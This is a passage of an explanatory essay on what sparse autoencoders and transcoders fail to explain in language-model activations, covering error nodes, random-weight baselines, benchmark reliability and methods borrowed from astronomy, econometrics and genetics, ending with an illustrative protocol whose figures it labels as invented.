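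The unexplained part is also larger on some prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, in a prompt with scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. They note that the transcoder probably does badly on such unusual text. Anyone using these graphs to look for misuse would often want to examine unusual text, so a good average score is little reassurance.

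### Later scores

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of choosing the active features in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, using scores averaged over 100 prompts.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
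| TopK over a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK over all layers together | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Their own method, the last one, is best on all three measures. JumpReLU leaves the most variance unexplained but comes second on both other measures. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives the graph more paths that avoid error nodes. Even with the best method, nearly two-fifths of the influence on the output starts from or passes through something unexplained. The model had answered these prompts correctly, so the figures may not apply to its mistakes.

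Other work has also found that lower reconstruction error does not always bring better results. In a 2025 report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues added a linear shortcut to GPT-2 transcoders. The reconstruction error fell but the replacement score did not improve, possibly because the shortcuts passed on errors from earlier layers. They also wrote that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 300 conversations in which features from an SAE with a slightly larger error (0.167 instead of 0.162) did better than the more accurate SAE's features averaged over each turn.

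A high replacement score does not mean anyone understands the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that using all of a model's own neurons as the features gives a perfect score of 1.0, because nothing is left over. But individual neurons are often hard to interpret, which is why researchers turned to transcoders. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope's transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

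Neither score tests whether the features have the effects shown in the graph. When someone changes a feature in the rewritten model, the error nodes keep their recorded values, although the real error would probably change too. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of such changes in the rewritten and original models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more in later layers.

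### Removing the error nodes

In a project at AI Safety Camp, Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and two co-authors investigated what error nodes contribute to one grammatical task. They gave Gemma 2 2B phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the verb has to agree with "girls". Their circuits used SAEs at every layer, with the SAE errors as the error nodes. If *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the incorrect one, the faithfulness of a partly disabled model is

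[*m*(partly disabled) − *m*(fully disabled)] / [*m*(intact) − *m*(fully disabled)].

Faithfulness is 1 if the model performs as well as the intact model and 0 if it performs as badly as one with every part of the circuit replaced by its average value. When the intact model gives the two forms nearly equal probability, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take extreme values. Kutsyk and his co-authors therefore kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of the 50,538. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this reduced the average faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53, so the original figure depended heavily on outliers.

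They then replaced the error nodes at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers. The features could still respond to the sentence, but faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it back to 0.75–0.85. Much of the earlier error nodes' influence therefore seems to pass through those features.

No single error node was responsible. Removing the error nodes from a few neighbouring layers at a time did only moderate damage in the first half of the network, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. A model can often compensate for a small loss, so individual nodes may still be important despite the mild effects.

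Kutsyk and his co-authors suggested that the error nodes contain unfinished versions of features that the model builds up over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might detect such a feature only once it is complete. They acknowledged that the error nodes might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs had missed, though they found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss something as common as verb agreement. Restoring the later features would help in either case, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

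A reader proposed a more mundane explanation in the comments. Without its error term, a reconstruction may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and they may fail for that reason alone. The missing error would then matter without containing any information about the sentence. Kutsyk replied that error nodes copied from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number made the model favour the other verb form. An error that only kept activations realistic should not do that. The reader agreed that this greatly weakened the explanation, but thought both effects might be present.

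The reader also suggested splitting the errors into linear and nonlinear parts to see which restored performance. Engels and colleagues had found that both parts harm predictions on general text, but the answer could differ for a particular task. The project's results are preliminary and cover one kind of sentence in one small model. A diagram showing only the named features would have left out something the model needed for that task.

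### Evidence of training data in the error

The error can also contain information that a user of the SAE wants to remove. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 conference paper, studies membership inference, or working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The documents came from fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of texts. The paper splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, and trains a separate detector on each.

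In experiments on Pythia, a family of open models, detectors worked worse on the reconstructions than on the full activations, but recovered much of the lost signal from the errors. The errors were more informative than the reconstructions in all ten combinations of model and SAE tested, across six model families. The length of the activations, the length of the documents and the words in them did not explain this, and neither did chance, according to a permutation test with shuffled labels.

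One plausible reason is that SAEs are usually trained on general text, where a direction that marks whether the model has seen a particular document is of little use. Whatever the reason, a privacy method that deletes or weakens SAE features may leave the evidence in place. An inspector who examines only the features could conclude that the model retains no trace of a document when a detector could still find one.

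This is a different kind of evidence from the verb experiment. A detector shows that the error contains information, but not that the model uses it to produce text. The presence of that information may be enough to harm privacy, but explaining the model's behaviour would also require an experiment that changes the error and observes the output.

### Explaining less variance but preserving more behaviour

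Much of the variance in an activation is information carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately on several layers learn the same things repeatedly. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, subtract the predictable part first. If **h**₁ and **h**₂ are the activations at two layers, they fit a linear prediction of the later one and train the second SAE on the remainder,

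**r** = **h**₂ − (**Ah**₁ + **c**).

To rebuild **h**₂, they apply the same prediction to the reconstruction of **h**₁ and add the SAE's reconstruction of **r**. They call the result a residualized SAE, or ReSAE.

On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 per cent of the variance, depending on how many directions were active, while ReSAEs explained 78 to 86 per cent. But the ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every level of sparsity when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers. Each SAE received the original activation as its input. With 320 active directions, the cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

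A harder test lets each replacement affect the input to the next SAE. On Gemma 2 9B, with four to seven layers replaced, ordinary SAEs raised the cross-entropy by 1.59 to 2.37, and ReSAEs by 0.74 to 1.09. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell to between a fifth and an eleventh of its original value with ordinary SAEs, and to between a half and a third with ReSAEs. Choosing between the two methods by variance explained on Pythia would have favoured the one that was usually worse at preserving predictions. The damage is still severe with ReSAEs, so reconstructions that look acceptable one layer at a time may not be a usable substitute for the model when combined.

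Poduval and colleagues also compared the harm from replacing all the layers together with the sum of the harms from replacing each one alone. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, the joint harm was much smaller than the sum, perhaps because information lost at one layer cannot be lost again at the next. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active directions, the joint harm was much closer to the sum. Mill's method of residues requires effects to add up in this way, and the closer the harms come to adding up, the better single-layer tests predict the effect of replacing several layers together.

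Ordinary SAEs did better than ReSAEs on some tests. On Pythia, they preserved predictions better in the harder test when only 40 directions were active, and ReSAEs did better only at 160. Ordinary SAEs were also usually better for removing a misleading association from a classifier without damaging the useful information in it. An SAE that is good for replacing several layers may therefore be a poor choice for deleting a particular piece of information.

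## Which techniques transfer to neural network explanations

Like astronomers, Poduval and colleagues subtracted what they could already predict before studying the rest. Other techniques from astronomy, economics and genetics could help researchers study SAE errors, but each depends on conditions that neural networks do not always meet.

### How the settings differ

People who study a neural network have advantages that Le Verrier and Newcomb lacked. They can read every activation almost exactly, run the same text through the network again, and change a single number inside it and observe the effect. They also know the total they are trying to explain, because they can directly measure the activation that an SAE is supposed to reconstruct. Geneticists have to estimate how heritable intelligence is, and they have argued about the answer for years.

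*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats a network and its inputs as a fully specified causal model, because a known function computes each quantity from earlier ones. An unseen planet can disturb an orbit, but every cause of an activation is in the input or the earlier layers, so only the explanation can be missing a cause.

The disadvantage is that the study of neural networks has no equivalent of Newton's theory. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody can check directly how well an SAE has learned a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Techniques that need plentiful data or controlled experiments should therefore transfer better than techniques that need a trustworthy model whose predictions can be subtracted.

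### Regressing the error on properties of the text

Auxiliary regression requires a candidate variable that has already been measured. For language models, measuring is easy because a program can label any amount of text by language, topic or part of speech. But thinking of the right property to measure is as hard as it was for the economists who studied money demand.

Engels and colleagues regressed the error on the activation and found that much of the error was predictable. This result doesn't show what the error represents, because an activation mixes everything the model has computed about the text. The detectors for training documents come closer to showing that, because they link the error to one named property. No one seems to have published a systematic search through a long list of named properties.

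Searching an SAE's error for missing features would need a precaution, inferred here from econometrics rather than taken from work on SAEs. Suppose an SAE has a feature for French but none for French legal writing. Training fits the SAE's directions by minimizing squared error, so the direction for French will absorb part of the missing feature, as a regression slope does when a correlated variable is left out. The researcher should therefore first regress the label for French legal writing on the SAE's feature strengths, then regress the SAE's error on the part of the label that those strengths don't predict.

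The other precaution is not to overstate the sample size. Tokens from one article share a topic and a style, so 100,000 tokens from 100 articles amount to far fewer than 100,000 independent observations. Treating them as independent would produce spurious relations, as it does with economic series that drift. To get a fair null baseline, a researcher could move whole sequences of labels from one document to another instead of shuffling labels token by token.

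### Comparing the errors of separately trained SAEs

Physicists compare the residuals of different gravitational-wave detectors because most of the noise in each detector is its own. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights offer a similar comparison. Suppose their errors are

**e**₁ = **s** + **u**₁ and **e**₂ = **s** + **u**₂,

where **s** is a shared part and the **u**'s are unrelated to each other and to **s**. The average of **e**₁ · **e**₂ then equals the average squared length of **s**. If each SAE leaves 25 per cent of the variance unexplained and the average product comes to 20 per cent, the other 5 points are accidents of training. Averaging the two reconstructions should then leave 22.5 per cent unexplained, which is easy to check. This calculation is an inference from the detector tests, and the published seed comparisons match features instead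 of errors.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature of one SAE with its best counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 42 per cent for SAEs with 32,000 directions on Pythia 160M and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

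Many of the features that were not shared between seeds still had good descriptions, so a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features. Longer training increased agreement between seeds, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Agreement was also higher for an older type of SAE, which penalises the sum of feature strengths, than for TopK SAEs.

Agreement between dictionaries needs a baseline too, because two large random dictionaries will contain some similar directions by chance. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated how much similarity to expect from chance alone. When SAEs were trained on a small arithmetic network, their reconstruction error stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data. Their dictionaries then agreed no better than random ones, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A researcher who stopped training when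 the error levelled off would have had a largely arbitrary dictionary, even though it reconstructed the data well.

SAEs that learn different features may still make similar errors. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens, which suggests that a substantial part of their error is shared. However, the method could be causing this shared error, just as biased solar observations had created false agreement before Spencer Jones. SAEs trained from different seeds still share a design, a training text and a sparsity rule, so a better comparison would vary these as well.

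The SAEs in a public collection may not be independent even in their starting weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed.

### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the researchers used a standard analysis that made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons* collects evidence that interpretability methods can fail in a similar way, by finding plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

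Researchers can build a good null baseline for a neural network by randomising its weights and keeping its architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In some versions they kept the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They also made a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the network got no usable information about the text.

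They trained SAEs on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged whether highlighted words fitted it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks.

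A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that is active only on "trainers" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Training had produced more abstract features, which the average description score did not reflect.

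*The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to several randomised copies, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies).

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, by training simple classifiers to read information from its activations. Classifiers at every layer told positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 20 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only classifiers at the middle layers did significantly better. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so a classifier had to outperform those on every copy to be significant at the 5 per cent level. More copies would give a finer test.

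Researchers could apply the same test to SAE errors, although this is again an inference. If a linear map predicted the errors just as well for SAEs trained on random networks, the predictability that Engels and colleagues found would not be evidence of features created by training. It might come from the text, or from the way SAEs use only a few directions at a time.

### Dictionaries with random parts

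The true features of a real network's activations are unknown, so some researchers make artificial activations with known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 3,200 known directions that Shi and colleagues describe. Three types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though each had the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, 20. The TopK SAE explained as much variance but recovered 43 per cent of the features. An unexplained fraction of about 29 per cent was therefore compatible with finding a twelfth of the features or nearly half of them.

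When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, a related type, explained about two-thirds of the variance but closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions. The features in these experiments were independent of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK showed no comparable advantage on real activations.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is how accurately a single feature identifies a concept such as a profession, where guessing gives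 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's conclusion that the random versions match trained SAEs goes too far. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two models, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The best match, the version with a nearly random decoder, also still has plenty of room to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If it turns that far towards a feature that was at right angles to it, its similarity to that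 feature reaches 0.6, whereas chance would typically give about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

Scores for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be compared with a random baseline. A probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence that the SAE has found real concepts when a random decoder scores 0.69. The baseline can also show that a test has stopped working. At layer 19, every version had an editing score between 0.49 and 0.51, so that test could hardly distinguish a trained SAE from a random one.

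### Checking the tests themselves

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The most stable scores varied by about 0.2 per cent. Scores on one version of the targeted probe perturbation test varied by 23 per cent, so a single run of that version gives little information about an SAE.

Another check used artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one, which contained the 4,096 most common features and always gave their exact strengths. The perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the trained ones on a test of how well an SAE can remove a misleading association. With some settings, the better SAEs tended to score worse. Scores on both of these tests could also fall as an SAE was trained for longer. Probing did better, with scores that generally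 followed the true quality of the dictionary, but one version gave almost every SAE more than 99 per cent on single features, so it couldn't separate good SAEs from very good ones.

In a comparison of four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance variation. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure the size of the residual more reliably than almost anything else about an SAE, although in the artificial data that size revealed little about the features.

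### Estimating a total before finding its parts

GREML, the method used to estimate the total effect of common genetic variants on height, requires a class of causes defined in advance, a measure of how similar two people are in those causes, and pairs of people who do not also share an environment.

Engels and colleagues' estimate of absent features has the same aim, but it relies on extrapolation, which misled Goldstein about the genetics of height.

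A closer analogue would start with a class of text properties, such as everything a grammar program can label. For tokens *j* and *k*, let the similarity be the average product of their labels, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the properties add small and unrelated contributions to the error, then

expected **e**ⱼ · **e**ₖ = *V* × similarity,

where *V* is the part of the error's variance due to the whole class. The slope of a line through many pairs would estimate *V*. Tokens from the same document would have to be excluded, as Yang and colleagues excluded relatives. No SAE study seems to have tried this, and the assumptions are doubtful, because grammar goes along with topic and style. A researcher could test the method first by adding known directions to real activations and checking whether it recovers their total.

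GREML may also be unnecessary for most properties. Geneticists needed it because they had more variants than people. Activations are easy to collect in large numbers, so an ordinary regression tested on new documents can directly measure the joint contribution of a few thousand labels. GREML would be more useful for very rare properties, which SAEs also tend to miss.

Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) borrows from genetics directly, though to study a whole network instead of an SAE's error. The network learned to predict five simulated traits in 10,000 individuals from 64 places in the genome. The analysis calculates how sensitive each prediction is to each place. If place *i* interacts with place *j*, the sensitivity for one individual should be

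*β*ᵢ + *β*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on which version the individual has at *j*. Averaging over individuals gives the additive effect *β*ᵢ, and half the difference between the two groups gives the interaction *β*ᵢⱼ. The method recovered both kinds of effect. The conditions were ideal, since both versions were equally common everywhere, places were uncorrelated, and each interacted with at most one other. Features in a language model are unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

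### Recovering hidden variables from the error

A feature that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses would change many coordinates of its error at once, just as an unrecorded batch changes the measured expression of many genes. Researchers who train a second SAE on the errors of the first are therefore already using a version of surrogate variable analysis.

The genetic procedure would need a different null baseline, and no SAE study appears to have tested one for this purpose. The coordinates of an activation are correlated for many reasons, so almost any set of errors would look structured compared with a version in which each coordinate is shuffled separately. A stricter baseline would be random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the errors. If a second SAE reconstructs the real errors better than it reconstructs these vectors, the errors contain structure beyond the correlations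 between coordinates.

The original dictionary may also have absorbed part of a missing feature. To recover the whole feature, a researcher could find the tokens on which the second SAE's new feature is active, then look for its direction in the full activations on those tokens. Leek and Storey similarly went back to the original data. Other features that tend to occur on the same tokens would contaminate the result. To separate them, researchers can write pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and compare their activations, which geneticists can't do with patients.

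### Testing a proposed cause by intervention

Mill would have wanted researchers to test a suspected cause by producing it and observing its effect. Astronomers could not do this with a planet, but network researchers can add a direction to an activation, remove it, or copy it from another sentence, as Kutsyk and his co-authors did with error nodes.

The experiment has to produce a result that would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong. Almost any large enough change will disturb a network, and the editing scores above show that even partly random dictionaries allow some targeted changes. An intervention therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as a shift of equal length made from the difference between two unrelated errors.

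A successful intervention may still fail to single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes the effect of changing a component from the claim that the mechanism resides there. The effect is well defined because the researcher knows both the network and the change exactly. The claim about the mechanism does not follow from it, since several routes through a network may each be sufficient for the same behaviour. If a researcher removes one route, another can take over.

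In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that computed the function perfectly on their own. The neurons in each sub-network could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations with no residual.

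They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' internal variables under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of sub-network explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but more than one remained.

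These are toy networks, and fewer rival explanations may fit a language model that has to do thousands of things. Still, underdetermination is worse here than it was for Mercury, because several explanations can fit the data perfectly and also predict the result of every intervention tested. Astronomers resolved Mercury's case by testing rival explanations where their predictions differed. Researchers can do the same by choosing interventions for which two candidate explanations predict different results, instead of adding more whose results both predict correctly.

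### A protocol for one SAE's error

Korznikov and colleagues recommend testing new types of SAE by training the three partly random versions on the same data, scoring them on the same tests, using several seeds where possible, and judging each test separately. The longer sequence below is for investigating what a single SAE leaves out. It is an inference from the cases above, not a published procedure, and its results are invented to show how each step would work.

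1. **Prepare the error.** Divide the documents into three sets, for exploring, testing and confirming. Remove any single direction that dominates the variance, as Delisle and Tan did, and train the SAE on what is left. Suppose it leaves 25 per cent unexplained.
2. **Run the null baseline.** Fit a linear map from activation to error, and suppose it predicts half of the error's variance on new documents. Repeat the whole process on 19 copies of the network with random weights. If the copies give 20 to 30 per cent, *p* is 1/20, or 0.05. If they also give about 50 per cent, the predictability is no sign of anything the network has learned. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed on one processor, training the 19 SAEs would take nine or ten days.
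3. **Find the shared part.** Train a second SAE of a different type, from a different seed and on different text. If the products of the two errors average 20 per cent of the activation's variance, most of the error is worth pursuing. If they average 3 per cent, better training is the more promising course.
4. **Look for a candidate.** Train a small SAE on the errors and another on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance. Keep directions that appear in the errors of both original SAEs. Suppose one of them is active mainly inside quotation marks.
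5. **Test the candidate.** In the second set of documents, label every token as quoted or unquoted. Regress the labels on the SAE's existing features, then regress the error on the remainder. Suppose this explains 1 per cent of the error, more than in any of 999 trials with labels moved between documents, so that *p* is 0.001. If several candidates were tested, the threshold should be stricter.
6. **Predict, then intervene.** Write down the expected result before opening the third set. For example, copying this part of the error from a quoted sentence into an unquoted one should make a closing quotation mark more likely, and the reverse swap should make it less likely. Suppose the probability rises from 2 to 11 per cent, while control shifts of the same length leave it between 1 and 3. The model then uses the direction for this prediction, though it may have other routes to the same result.
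7. **Add the source and start again.** Put the direction into the dictionary, refit the SAE and recalculate the error on text that played no part in the search. The error should shrink where the text contains quotations and stay about the same elsewhere. If it grows elsewhere, the new direction has probably displaced something else, and the candidate needs another look before the next round.
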